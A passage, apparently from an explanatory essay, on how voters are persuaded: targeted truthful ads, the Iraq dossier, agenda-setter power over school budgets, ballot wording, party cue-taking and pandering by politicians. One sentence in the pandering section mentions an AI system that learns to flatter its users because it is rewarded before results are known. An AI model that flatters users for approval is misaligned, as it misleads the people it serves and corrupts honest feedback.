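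The results also depend on the assumption that voters have no other source of information. Akkar (2025), in *Optimally Dictatorial Committees*, studies a committee whose members can make an effort to investigate for themselves after a lobbyist has published his own test. He finds that the best rule is to let the most demanding member decide alone. Compared with any other voting rule, this never makes the committee more likely to block a good policy or pass a bad one, and it never requires more effort from the members. The lobbyist knows that the most demanding member would investigate if she had serious doubts, so he gives her enough evidence to make that unnecessary. However, Akkar assumes that all members want to pass good policies and reject bad ones. In a legislature whose parties disagree about what a good policy is, his rule would let one party make every decision.

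*Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, 2019) considers a large electorate in which each voter already has a little information. A public announcement can't change the result in such an electorate, for much the same reason that a large jury is usually right in Condorcet's theorem. But a persuader who sends voters separate, coordinated private messages can bring about any result, even the opposite of what informed voters would choose.

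He does this by making voters unsure of the quality of other people's messages. Usually everyone receives a correct message, but occasionally almost everyone receives an empty one and a few people receive a false one. A voter who cares only about the outcome of the election should ask what would be true if her vote decided it. Close elections happen mostly when the messages are bad, so she concludes that her own message is probably false and votes against it. Few real voters reason like this, though Heese and Lauermann give examples in which the method still works when many voters follow their own opinions. Their finding suggests that private messages are hard to guard against in theory, but it is weaker evidence that any campaign has used them this way.

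### Telling different voters different truths

Campaigns have long sent different messages to different groups. Titova (2025), in *Targeted Advertising in Elections*, notes that John F. Kennedy's campaign distributed two million pamphlets about civil rights to African American churches in 1960, and that George W. Bush's campaign sent letters opposing gay marriage to evangelical households in 2004. She asks whether a candidate can win this way without saying anything false.

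In her model, a challenger knows what his policy will be and voters don't. He can describe it vaguely, but the description must include his actual policy. In a local-tax version of her numerical example, his plan could change each household's bill by anything from a $1,000 cut to a $1,000 rise, with every amount equally likely. One group of voters wants a $200 cut, another wants a $400 rise, and he needs both groups to win. The further the tax ends up from what a voter wants, the faster that voter's dissatisfaction grows.

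If all voters see the same advertisements, he can't win. Any evidence that makes a cut look more likely on average puts off the second group, and any evidence that makes a rise look more likely puts off the first. Both groups would rather keep the tax as it is.

Suppose his plan is a rise of $100. He tells the first group that the change will be between a cut of $400 and a rise of $200. The middle of that range, a cut of $100, is just attractive enough to win their votes. He tells the second group that the change will be between a cut of $400 and a rise of $800. The middle of that range, a rise of $200, is just enough to win theirs. Both statements are true. He can win this way whenever his plan lies between a cut of $400 and a rise of $200, which gives him a 30 percent chance in an election he would otherwise be certain to lose. If the second group wanted a rise of $500 instead, his chance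 would go up to about 34 percent, because people who dislike the present tax more will accept a wider range of alternatives.

Titova recommends making all political advertisements public. If the first group saw what the challenger had told the second, the two groups would have the same information and he would lose.

The model favours the challenger by assuming that his opponent doesn't advertise and that voters judge only the advertisement they receive. If someone in the second group asked what a victory for the challenger would imply, she would realise that the first group must also have voted for him, so the plan is probably a small tax cut or close to it. She would then vote against him. Titova defends the assumption about voters by citing research on people who vote to express support and pay little attention to whether their vote changes the result. The 30 percent comes from the example's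 numbers and is not an estimate of what targeting achieves in real campaigns.

### The Iraq dossier

The British Parliament relied on the government for the facts when it voted on the invasion of Iraq. On 24 September 2002, Tony Blair's government published a dossier about Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, based largely on secret intelligence. Most members of Parliament could not see the original reports or question the sources. In the foreword, Blair wrote that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Six months earlier, the Joint Intelligence Committee, a group of senior officials who assess intelligence for ministers, had called the intelligence on Iraq's weapons "sporadic and patchy".

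On 18 March 2003, the House of Commons voted 396 to 217 against an amendment stating that the case for war with Iraq was not yet proven. It then approved military action by 412 votes to 149. After the invasion, search teams found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction.

A committee led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reviewed the intelligence in 2004. It found no deliberate distortion but concluded that the dossier went to the outer limits of what the intelligence could support. It also criticised the government for leaving out the intelligence committee's warnings about how thin the evidence was. For example, the dossier included a claim that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order, without explaining that this probably referred to short-range battlefield weapons. Some newspapers took it to mean missiles that could reach British bases in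 Cyprus. Sir John Chilcot's public inquiry reported in 2016 that the government had presented the threat with more certainty than the intelligence justified.

This differs from the prosecutor's case because the government had not committed to publishing whatever it learned. It saw the intelligence before deciding what to publish and how confident to sound. MPs also didn't know how the intelligence services had obtained their information, so they couldn't discount it as the judge discounts the prosecutor's tests. And MPs had another source in the United Nations inspectors, who had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and reported publicly that they had found no stockpiles.

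The largest difference is that a prosecutor designs his investigation knowing exactly how it might mislead, whereas the government seems to have misled itself too. Chilcot found that neither the intelligence committee nor the officials making policy had examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had the weapons. That was the question most likely to weaken the case for war, but they appear to have left it out because they were sure Iraq still had them.

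No one can say how many MPs the dossier persuaded, since party loyalty and the alliance with the United States also mattered. By the time they voted, tens of thousands of British troops were already in the region. Blair told the Commons that it could hold to its course or order the troops to stand down and turn back. So in March, some MPs who might have voted against a deployment the previous September had to decide whether to reverse it.

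### Take it or leave it

An *agenda setter* is a person or body that decides which proposal people vote on and, in some cases, what happens if they reject it. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much power this gives the setter even when voters know all the facts.

Suppose a school board can put one budget to a public vote and wants to spend as much as possible. The median voter wants a budget of $100 million, and as many voters want more than that as want less. She dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If voters reject the proposal, the law sets the budget at $40 million, which is $60 million less than she wants. She would therefore accept anything up to $160 million, which is $60 million more than she wants. The board proposes $160 million, or a dollar less to be safe, and wins.

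If two candidates were competing for her vote, each would do best to offer $100 million. The school board has no competitor, so she can't hold out for a better proposal. When the fallback is below what she wants, the most the board can get is

largest budget = 2 × median voter's ideal − fallback

A worse fallback therefore leads to a bigger budget. The board can get $120 million if the fallback is $80 million, and $200 million if it is zero. If the fallback is $100 million or more, the board can't raise spending.

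Giving voters a veto over every dollar can therefore leave them with less control. If schools may not spend anything without voters' approval, rejecting a proposed budget leaves them with nothing, so most voters will accept a very large budget to keep the schools open. Romer and Rosenthal show that most voters may be better off if the board can levy some tax without asking them. They made the same point about a bill then before the US Congress that would have required the whole budget of government programmes to be justified from zero every five years. An agency that writes its own proposal might welcome such a rule if Congress was unwilling to let its programme close.

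The setter doesn't need selfish motives. Romer and Rosenthal describe a typical setter as a school superintendent who may sincerely believe that the community needs better schools.

If the setter can make several proposals in a row, voters may lose even the protection of a good fallback. Suppose three voters have $30 each and the setter has nothing. She first proposes $31 each for the first and second voters and nothing for the third, which leaves $28 for her. Once that passes, she proposes $32 for the first voter, nothing for the second and $1 for the third, and keeps $57. She then proposes nothing for the first, $1 for the second and $2 for the third, and keeps $87 of the original $90. Each proposal passes because two of the three voters gain a dollar from it.

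Voters can't always stop this by thinking ahead. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) prove that the setter gets her favourite outcome even when voters foresee her later proposals, whatever the initial fallback. Their proof requires that she can always find some change that both she and a majority would like. This is true when voters are dividing money, but not for the single school budget, because once spending is at or above the median voter's ideal, no majority wants to raise it.

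### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon was an unusually good place to test the setter model. School districts there could levy a certain amount without a vote but needed voters' approval for anything more. Romer and Rosenthal explain that this amount, the fallback if voters rejected a budget, was based on the district's spending in 1916, raised by 6 percent a year. Many districts had little or no fallback, so rejecting a budget could leave their schools without enough money to open. The formula had nothing to do with what residents wanted sixty years later. If school boards had to offer what the median voter wanted, the fallback shouldn't have affected spending, but if they were using it as a threat, similar districts should have spent more where it was lower.

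Later research found signs of this. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* reports that large Oregon districts that held votes between 1981 and 1986 used low fallbacks and the implied threat of closing schools to get more money than voters wanted to spend. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992) similarly reports that, across 544 New York State districts in the 1975–76 school year, large districts behaved more like the model's budget-maximising setter, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted.

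The weakness of such studies is that researchers cannot observe the median voter's preferred budget and have to estimate it from things like income and house values. Large districts may differ from small ones in ways these estimates miss.

A change in Oregon law gave better evidence. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" let a school district spend at least as many dollars as it had the year before, even if voters rejected its proposal. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal find that this sharply limited the setter's ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. This fits the model well, because the state changed the fallback and left school boards in charge of the proposals. But the safety net also protected the large budgets boards had already won. If a district had used a fallback of $40 million to get $160 million, then $160 million became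 its new fallback, and the board had no reason to propose less.

Oregon's voters could also resist more than the simple model allows. If they rejected a budget, the district could try again a limited number of times, so a board unsure of what voters would accept had reason to propose a high budget first and lower it after a defeat. In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal built a statistical model of these repeated votes to estimate how much superintendents learned from each defeat. Rosenthal acknowledges in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the original model places enormous restrictions on the political process. The model's predictions depend on what the setter wants, how far ahead voters look and what each side knows.

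### Voters who don't know the proposal

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, voters know exactly what the board is proposing. Lupia (1992), in *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information*, instead models voters who know the current policy but not what the proposal would do, which fairly describes many people facing a long ballot measure.

The setter then has no reason to compromise. If voters can't tell a $160 million budget from a $200 million one, a board that prefers $200 million will ask for it. Since voters can't react to the actual proposal, whether it wins depends on what they already believe about the board. Voters who are very unhappy with the current policy are more likely to accept the alternative, whatever it contains.

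Such ignorance can also hurt the setter. Suppose voters know that the board wants $200 million but can't understand the text of the measure. They will assume that the measure would set the budget at $200 million. The median voter will then choose the fallback of $40 million, because it is $60 million below the budget she wants, while $200 million is $100 million above it. She and the board would both prefer $150 million to the fallback, but voters would reject that proposal too, because they can't tell that the board has moderated its demand. A setter with unpopular aims therefore benefits from a proposal that voters can understand.

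Voters can learn something from what a setter spends to get a measure onto the ballot. Lupia notes that successful sponsors of measures on California's November 1988 ballot spent an average of $755,000 just to qualify. Suppose voters can work out that the campaign would not be worth its cost unless it moved the budget by at least $30 million from the fallback of $40 million. The proposal must then be at most $10 million or at least $70 million, so anyone whose ideal budget is between $25 million and $55 million can safely vote no without reading it. A reliable endorsement can help in a similar way. If voters learn from it only that the proposal would raise the budget, everyone who already thinks $40 million is too high knows to vote no.

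Lupia tested the model in laboratory elections and counted how often the result matched what a fully informed majority would have chosen. It matched in 22 of 40 elections (55 percent) when voters knew nothing about the proposal and the setter paid nothing to make it, in 69 of 80 (86 percent) when the setter had to pay, and in 37 of 40 (92.5 percent) when voters were fully informed.

The improvement from 55 to 86 percent probably overstates how much voters learned. The share of individual votes that matched an informed voter's choice rose only from 67 to 73 percent. When a setter decided not to pay, no election took place, and Lupia counted keeping the current policy as the informed majority's choice. The small number of votes cast in the 80 rounds suggests that this happened often. The cost seems to have helped partly by deterring setters from making proposals.

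### The words on the ballot

Someone also has to describe the proposal to voters. In 2008, California voted on Proposition 8, a constitutional amendment to recognise only marriages between a man and a woman. Its supporters had collected signatures under the title "Limit on Marriage". The state's attorney general retitled it as a measure eliminating the right of same-sex couples to marry, and the supporters sued to stop him. Both titles described the same legal change accurately. The measure passed with about 52 percent of the vote.

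The political scientists Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan tested the effect of such choices in *When Does Ballot Language Influence Voter Choices?* (2015) by randomly varying the wording of ballot measures shown to people in a survey. Wording could change how people said they would vote, but it mattered much less once they had also seen campaign information such as arguments and endorsements. This suggests that whoever writes the ballot text has little influence over the vote on a famous measure like Proposition 8, and more over the vote on an obscure local bond that voters first encounter in the polling booth. A survey can only approximate a real vote, because respondents know that their answers won't decide anything.

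A *frame* is a description that draws attention to one consideration among several. In an experiment by Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault, 85 percent of people said they would allow a hate group to hold a rally when the question began with the importance of free speech, but only 45 percent did when it began with the risk of violence. People already knew that rallies involve free speech and can turn violent, so neither opening gave them new information. When people heard both considerations, they mostly answered in line with their own values.

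Dennis Chong and James Druckman explored this further in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). They asked several hundred people about a plan to limit a city's spread. Some read that the plan would protect open space or that it would raise housing costs. People in an earlier test had rated both arguments as strong. Other participants read weak arguments, for example that ordinary voters weren't competent to decide such a complicated matter. Strong arguments changed people's opinions, but weak ones generally didn't, even when repeated. When people read strong arguments on both sides, the effects largely cancelled out.

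These participants read both sides within minutes and gave their opinions immediately afterwards. In later experiments, Chong and Druckman left days or weeks between the messages, and the most recent one usually had the most influence. This gives the wording of a ballot question an advantage, because it is the last description of the proposal that voters read before they decide.

Some governments therefore ask a body with no stake in the result to check the question. Before Scotland's 2014 independence referendum, the Scottish government proposed to ask voters, "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" The Electoral Commission, the independent body that oversees UK elections, tested the question on members of the public and found that "Do you agree" could lead people towards a yes. The Scottish government accepted the Commission's advice and dropped those words.

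## How party leaders move their supporters' opinions

Party leaders can tell their supporters how to answer a ballot question even when its wording is neutral. Supporters often take this advice, and some give up a view they already held. How often this happens is hard to measure, because a leader who agrees with her supporters may have persuaded them or adopted their view.

### Receiving, accepting and sampling

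*The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), by the political scientist John Zaller, gives the standard account of how political messages turn into opinions. In his model, people receive messages, accept some of them, and answer survey questions by sampling from what they have accepted.

Receiving a message means coming across it and understanding it. This depends on how intense the message is and on how closely the person generally follows politics, as Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, explain. People then tend to reject messages that clash with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. The chance that a message changes someone's mind is therefore

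chance of change = chance of receiving × chance of accepting once received

Suppose a conservative leader argues for a pension cut that most left-wing voters would dislike if they understood it. With illustrative numbers, left-wing voters might react like this:

| Attention to politics | Receive the message | Accept it once received | Change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 80% | 16% |
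| Medium | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| High | 95% | 15% | 14% |

The least attentive voters would be easy to convince but seldom hear a leader's argument. The most attentive hear it but reject it because they know who is making it and why, so moderately attentive voters are the easiest to persuade. But when a leader addresses her own side, her supporters have little reason to resist, so those who pay the most attention are the most likely to come to agree with her.

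Zaller's best evidence comes from the Vietnam War. Between 1964 and 1966 most American leaders supported the war, and a weaker antiwar message was just emerging. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, recalls that moderately informed liberals became more favourable to the war in those years, while highly informed liberals turned against it. This split makes sense if only the well informed had heard antiwar arguments from people they trusted. It is difficult to explain if liberals had simply been thinking harder about Vietnam.

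Moderately attentive voters aren't always the easiest to persuade. Some researchers find that campaigns have the most effect on the least attentive voters, others find the most effect on the most attentive, and others find no difference. The model is consistent with all of these results, since a heavily publicized message reaches nearly everyone and a little-publicized one reaches only the most attentive. This flexibility also makes the model harder to refute.

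The last step, sampling, affects what any opinion survey can measure. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that most people don't have a settled opinion. They answer survey questions from whichever ideas come to mind, especially ideas that the questionnaire or recent events have made prominent. Suppose a woman has four thoughts in favour of a wind farm and two against. If she answers from one of them at random, she will support the wind farm two times in three. If her party's leader then gives her four more thoughts against it, she will support it only 40 percent of the time, although she still believes everything she believed before.

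### Who is following whom

In December 2007, when George W. Bush was president, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the federal budget deficit a very important problem. By December 2011, when Barack Obama was president, Republicans were more likely to hold that view. Zaller reports that in both years the gap between the parties was widest among well-informed people. Both presidents ran deficits, so it looks very much as if people were taking their party's side.

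Other cases are harder to interpret. If a party's leaders and supporters both favour restrictions on abortion, the leaders may have convinced the supporters or adopted a view that was already popular among them. Opponents of abortion may also have joined the party because of its position.

The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels used a survey that questioned the same Americans in 1982 and 1997 to study whether people changed their party to fit their view on abortion or changed their view to fit their party. Over those years the correlation between party and views on abortion rose from 0.07 to 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among the best informed, it rose from 0.04 to 0.36. Achen and Bartels concluded that people who knew and cared a lot about abortion tended to change their party, while men who knew less about it were more likely to change their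 view to fit their party.

Leaders also choose positions with voters in mind. In 1963 President Kennedy told a friendly journalist that the United States had no chance of staying in Vietnam, but that he couldn't give the territory up to the Communists and then get re-elected. His public support for the war effort helped shape opinion, but his fear of losing re-election had already influenced the position he took. Zaller now thinks his book made leaders look more independent of the public than they are.

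Earlier researchers had noticed that once a campaign makes an issue prominent, voters' opinions on it match their choice of candidate more closely, and inferred that the campaign had led voters to give the issue more weight, an effect called priming. *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming* (Lenz, 2009) examined whether voters were instead adopting the views of candidates they already supported. It reanalysed four such cases using panel surveys, which interview the same people several times. If voters were choosing candidates on the issue, their earlier opinions should predict who switched candidates, whereas if they were following their candidate, their earlier choice of candidate should predict who changed opinion.

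In the 2000 presidential campaign, Al Gore attacked George W. Bush's plan to let workers invest part of their Social Security taxes in the stock market. As voters learned where the candidates stood, many adopted the position of the one they already preferred. Their earlier views on Social Security did little to predict whether they switched candidates.

Lenz extended the work in his book *Follow the Leader?* (2012) and found similar behaviour in American, British, Canadian and Dutch elections. Voters responded to a government's performance, particularly on the economy, according to a news release about the book, *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012), but they rarely left a candidate over policy.

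*Informed voters should see psychiatrists*, Lenz's article for the polling firm YouGov, illustrates the pattern with a 2012 poll. About 60 percent of respondents knew that Obama and the Democrats were more favourable to abortion rights than Mitt Romney and the Republicans. Among them, 74 percent of those who wanted abortion always to be legal approved of Obama's handling of the war in Afghanistan, compared with 14 percent of those who wanted it never to be legal. There was no such gap among the 40 percent who didn't know where the parties stood. Lenz argues that opinions on two such unrelated issues could be linked only if voters were following their party's leaders. But people who know the parties' positions may also have a more consistent political outlook than other people, so the panels are much better evidence than the poll.

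The panels usually cover one campaign, while the voters who changed party over abortion did so over many years. The panels also don't show why supporters adopted a candidate's position. Candidates usually give reasons for their positions, so a supporter who comes to agree may have been convinced by the reasons or may simply have trusted the candidate.

### Letters with and without reasons

Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, separated these explanations with the help of eight Democratic state legislators from one Midwestern state. The researchers first asked voters about four issues. The legislators then wrote to randomly chosen constituents on official letterhead, taking a position that the recipient had opposed or had no opinion on. A week later, interviewers surveyed the voters again by telephone, with no apparent connection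 to the letters.

In 2013, half of 1,146 voters were assigned a letter from one legislator and the other half got nothing. Interviewers later reached 395 of these voters. In 2014, seven more legislators wrote about 17 issues, including the minimum wage, marijuana and driving licences for undocumented immigrants. This time everyone got a letter. Some letters took no position, some took one with hardly any justification, and others gave several paragraphs of reasons. In a letter about a state pension plan, the short justification was little more than a claim that the plan would have a positive impact on many residents. The long one described the success of the state's existing pension fund for public employees and the number of Americans with no retirement savings.

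The table shows how far voters moved towards their legislator on a scale where 0 means disagreement, 0.5 no opinion and 1 agreement. It also gives the change in the share who agreed or disagreed.

| Letter | Average move | Share agreeing | Share disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013: position with short arguments, compared with no letter | 0.063 | +6.5 points | −6.0 points |
| 2014: position with hardly any justification, compared with a neutral letter | 0.039 | +4.5 points | −7.1 points |
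| 2014: position with long arguments, compared with a neutral letter | 0.022 | +3.2 points | −3.5 points |

The first two average moves are statistically significant and the third isn't, but the difference between the two kinds of letter in 2014 could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the longer arguments helped, perhaps because few people read them. Someone at home can glance at a letter, see what the legislator thinks and throw it away.

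Disagreeing with constituents also did not visibly lower legislators' ratings. In 2014, voters who received a letter taking a position they had opposed rated their legislator about as highly as those who received a neutral one. Broockman and Butler could rule out an average fall of more than about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This is weaker reassurance for politicians than it sounds. The letters raised the share of voters who could correctly state their legislator's position by only 11 to 14 percentage points. If only those voters reacted, an average fall of 0.03 across all voters could reflect a fall of about a quarter of the scale among them. Voters also received only one letter, and no opponent wrote to attack it. Only a fifth of those who got the neutral letter in 2014 had heard of their legislator, so most voters had little loyalty to lose.

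### When a party reverses itself

Party leaders have a much larger audience, but researchers can't ask them to take positions at random. In *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021) used two sudden reversals by a Danish party. In 2010 the governing Liberals, a centre-right party, agreed to cut the maximum period for unemployment benefits from four years to two. In January 2011 their leader, Prime Minister Lars Løkke Rasmussen, proposed abolishing a popular early retirement scheme. The party had previously defended both the four-year benefit period and the retirement scheme.

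Slothuus and Bisgaard had interviewed the same Danes in five rounds timed around these events. Supporters' opinions shifted immediately and substantially towards the new position, even among people who had held the opposite view. In *Political Parties as Opinion Leaders*, an earlier article on the same events, Slothuus and Petersen judged the shifts to be as large as those typical of survey experiments.

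The timing makes it unlikely that the party was following a change in its supporters' opinions. Slothuus and Petersen also found that opinion divided along party lines, which the trouble in Denmark's public finances at the time doesn't easily explain. Bad economic news could have made cuts look more reasonable, but it should have done so for supporters of all parties. However, the Danish studies can't show whether supporters changed their minds because they trusted the party or because its arguments persuaded them, since the Liberals defended their new policies as well as announcing them.

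Supporters follow their party even when their own pay is at stake. Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021), in *Party over Pocketbook*, found that parties influenced opinion during a dispute over the salaries and work rights of Danish public employees. This is not limited to the right, since Nemčok et al. (2025, *Public Opinion Quarterly*) report that voters also followed a centre-left government that cut welfare. They suggest that this may be why researchers have struggled to find that voters punish governments for such cuts. Voters who come to support a cut before the next election have little reason to vote against the government because of it.

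Donald Trump made a different kind of test possible because he had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues at different times. *Does Party Trump Ideology* (Barber and Pope, 2019) surveyed about 1,300 Americans shortly after he took office in 2017. Some were asked, for instance, whether they supported a minimum wage above $10 an hour. Others were asked the same question after being told, truthfully, either that Trump supported it or that he opposed it.

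Barber and Pope found that people who called themselves conservatives were among the most likely to follow Trump, whether he took a liberal or a conservative position, even though someone who supports him because he is conservative should ignore him when he takes a liberal one. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and people who knew little about politics were also among the most likely to follow him. A later article, *Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cue-Taking*, notes that the effect of hearing a leader's position was stronger for Trump, but that Barber and Pope also found one among Democrats who heard Obama's position.

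Respondents answered seconds after hearing Trump's position, so it would have been the idea freshest in their minds, by Zaller and Feldman's account. The Danish panel is better evidence that people keep such opinions after the interview.

### Arguments still count

Party supporters still respond to the content of a policy when their leaders take a position on it. In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), the political scientist John Bullock gave several thousand Americans a long news article about a health-care proposal. He varied what the proposal would do and which party's legislators backed it. Most of the article described the policy, so participants had far more information than a party label. They followed their party to some extent, but the policy's content affected their opinions at least as much, and sometimes much more.

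In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested whether people still respond to a persuasive message when their party's leader disagrees with it. They showed 4,531 Americans messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. Some participants also learned that their party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's position often moved people more than the message did. But the message persuaded them about as much when they knew their leader disagreed as when they weren't told his position.

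If a message with evidence for a policy raises support by 5 points and a party leader's opposition lowers it by 8, support among people who hear both falls by about 3 points. An observer who saw only that drop might think they had ignored the evidence, but without it their support would have fallen by 8 points.

Survey participants have the argument on the screen in front of them, while the voters in Broockman and Butler's study could ignore it. Arguments therefore seem to persuade partisans who read them, but a trusted politician's position has the advantage of being much quicker to read.

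### Why campaigns change so few votes

Even if leaders can move opinion this easily, campaign contact seems to have little effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, nine of them their own, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). The experiments randomly chose which voters would receive contact such as mail, telephone calls or visits from canvassers. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the effect on candidate choice was zero.

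They found some exceptions. Contacting voters early in a campaign could change their minds, but the effect had usually faded by election day. Campaigns also had some success when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. Contact worked better in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where voters can't simply choose by party.

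These results measure changes in votes, whereas the studies of leaders measure changes in opinions about policy. A Danish Liberal who changes her mind about early retirement still votes Liberal. Lenz's voters likewise kept their candidate and changed their opinion about the policy, so the change didn't show up in their votes. By November, most Americans also know which party they prefer and have heard from both sides many times, so one more leaflet adds very little. The experiments measure only the effect of that extra leaflet, so they can't show what would happen if one party stopped campaigning altogether.

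Leaders and campaigns also tend to speak to different people. A leader has the most influence over supporters who already believe she shares their aims and knows the subject, the two conditions Lupia and McCubbins gave for persuasion. A campaign looking for new votes has to approach people who doubt at least one of them.

### Do the less informed follow more?

Barber and Pope found that people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to follow Trump, while Zaller and Lenz found the clearest signs of following among people who knew a lot. These results are compatible because Barber and Pope told their respondents what Trump thought. In ordinary life, people who pay no attention to politics often don't know what their party's leader has said, so they can't follow him. Less-informed people may therefore be easier to lead once a message reaches them, but they receive fewer messages.

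Political knowledge is a poor defence against party influence. It helps people recognise and reject the other side's messages, but it also helps them learn what their own side expects them to think. Caring about a particular issue seems to be a better defence, since some Americans changed party over abortion.

### Deference and control

Broockman and Butler point out that voters may have good reason to follow a politician. A constituent may reasonably assume that her legislator knows more than she does about pension plans, and adopt his position in place of a view she had barely considered. Even the Republicans who followed Trump in both directions could have been delegating the decision to him, much as a patient who trusts her doctor may start a drug on his advice one year and stop it on his advice the next.

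People who sensibly delegate judgment to their party should trust it less when they have reason to. Robison tested this in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* with three survey experiments, in which some people learned that their party had adopted a position because of lobbyists or donors. They followed the party significantly less than people who heard only its position. In real politics, however, parties seldom volunteer such information. Lenz is less optimistic, because he finds that voters often follow candidates without knowing whether those candidates are generally liberal or conservative, and so have little basis for believing that the candidates share their aims.

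Voters who defer to leaders on policy can still keep control if they judge those leaders by results and remove the ones who fail. This fits Lenz's finding that performance matters more to voters than policy. But party loyalty also affects how people see the results. In Lenz's 2012 poll, among people who knew where the parties stood on abortion, more than 60 percent of those most in favour of abortion rights said the economy was improving, compared with 9 percent of those most opposed. Slothuus and Bisgaard conclude that party leaders can sometimes influence how citizens interpret facts. A supporter who relies on a leader both for her opinion of a policy and for news of whether it worked has no independent way to find out that she should stop trusting him.

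## When politicians follow voters' mistakes

Voters' opinions also shape what leaders do, even when the leaders know those opinions are mistaken. Leaders *pander* when they do what voters already believe is right, against their own better information, to win approval. Kennedy did this over Vietnam when he continued a war he privately thought hopeless because he feared losing re-election.

Doing what voters want is often good representation. If voters would rather have lower taxes than better parks, a mayor who cuts taxes is serving their aims. But if they think a tax cut will pay for itself, and she cuts taxes knowing it won't, she is pandering. Voters left the decision to her partly because she could find out more than they could, but she made the same choice they would have made without her.

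### Why the popular choice is safer

Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts gave the standard explanation in *Leadership and Pandering* (2001). In their model, voters want to keep a politician who knows what works, but they often have to judge his knowledge by the policy he chooses, before they can see its results.

A hypothetical state wants to reduce wildfire damage. Its governor can buy fire-fighting aircraft (policy A) or burn off undergrowth every winter (policy B). Voters think there is a 60 percent chance that A is the right policy. Half of all governors know which policy is right. The other half have only a hint, perhaps from a quick study, which is correct two times in three. Each governor knows which kind he is, but voters don't.

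The table shows what 300 such governors would do if they all followed their information and A was right in 60 percent of cases.

| | Choose A | Choose B |
|---|---|---|
| Governors who know | 90 | 60 |
| Governors with a hint | 80 | 70 |
| Share who know | 53% | 46% |

Choosing A makes a governor look slightly better informed, because voters expect A to be right and informed governors choose the right policy more often. If voters think his challenger has an even chance of knowing the right policy, he wins by choosing A and loses by choosing B. B is the right policy for 40 of the 70 governors whose hint points to B. All 70 would therefore serve voters best by choosing B, but they would lose their jobs.

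Voters who anticipate this will think less of governors who choose A. If all 70 switched to A while the governors who know the truth kept acting on it, only informed governors would choose B, and choosing B would win elections. The incentives balance when ten of the 70 switch. Half of the governors who choose A then know the truth, and so do half of those who choose B. Pandering limits itself in this way only if the informed governors care enough about wildfires to act on their knowledge.

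### When voters see the results in time

The temptation disappears if voters always find out before the election which policy was right. A governor who turns out to be wrong can't have known which policy was right, so he loses. Of the governors who turn out to be right, 60 percent knew, so voters prefer any governor who was right to the challenger. A governor whose hint points to B now has a 57 percent chance of re-election if he chooses B and a 43 percent chance if he chooses A.

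Results are much less effective when they might not arrive in time. A governor who chooses A keeps his job unless the results prove him wrong, while one who chooses B loses it unless they prove him right. A Stanford GSB article (2011) on Shotts's research calls this an asymmetric burden of proof. In the wildfire example, a governor who knows that B is right gains by choosing it if the chance of timely results is above one half. A governor with only a hint that B is right needs a chance above seven in eight. Anyone rewarded before the results are known has a similar reason to please whoever gives the reward, including an AI system that learns to flatter its users.

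The challenger's strength also matters, because pandering is most tempting in a close race. If voters give the challenger only a 40 percent chance of knowing, the governor is safe with either policy until results arrive, so he can choose B. If they give the challenger 58 percent, the governor can win only if his policy has been shown to work, so he should choose whichever policy is more likely to succeed.

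Canes-Wrone and Shotts found a similar pattern among American presidents. According to a news release on Newswise, presidents followed public opinion most closely when re-election was near, and those with approval ratings well above or below average were the most willing to take unpopular positions. Approval only roughly indicates how narrow the next election will be, but simple fear of voters would not explain why unpopular presidents took such risks.

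A politician may even choose an unpopular policy that he thinks is wrong. Suppose the results of using aircraft are clear after one summer, while those of controlled burning take a decade, and voters think there is a 45 percent chance that the challenger knows which policy is better. If a governor's hint points to aircraft and he follows it, he has a one-in-four chance of being proved wrong. If he chooses burning instead, voters think there is a 46 percent chance that he knows, slightly higher than for the challenger, and nothing can change their minds before the election.

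### Which decisions should politicians make?

In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), Maskin and Tirole analyze pandering to work out which decisions voters should leave to elected officials. In their model, every official knows the right policy, but some want the opposite of what well-informed voters would want. Officials want to stay in office, and they also want a legacy, which means being the ones who carried out the policy they believe in.

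The model has two decisions, one after the other. Voters can make both by referendum, or leave them to a "judge", an official they can't remove, or to a "politician", who faces an election after the first decision. The figures in the table are for a case where the popular policy is right 60 percent of the time and 70 percent of officials share voters' interests.

| Who decides | Right decisions, on average, out of two |
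|---|---|
| Voters | 1.20 |
| A judge | 1.40 |
| A politician who puts office first, no results before the election | 1.30 |
| A politician who puts her legacy first, no results before the election | 1.44 |
| A politician who puts office first, results likely before the election | 1.70 |

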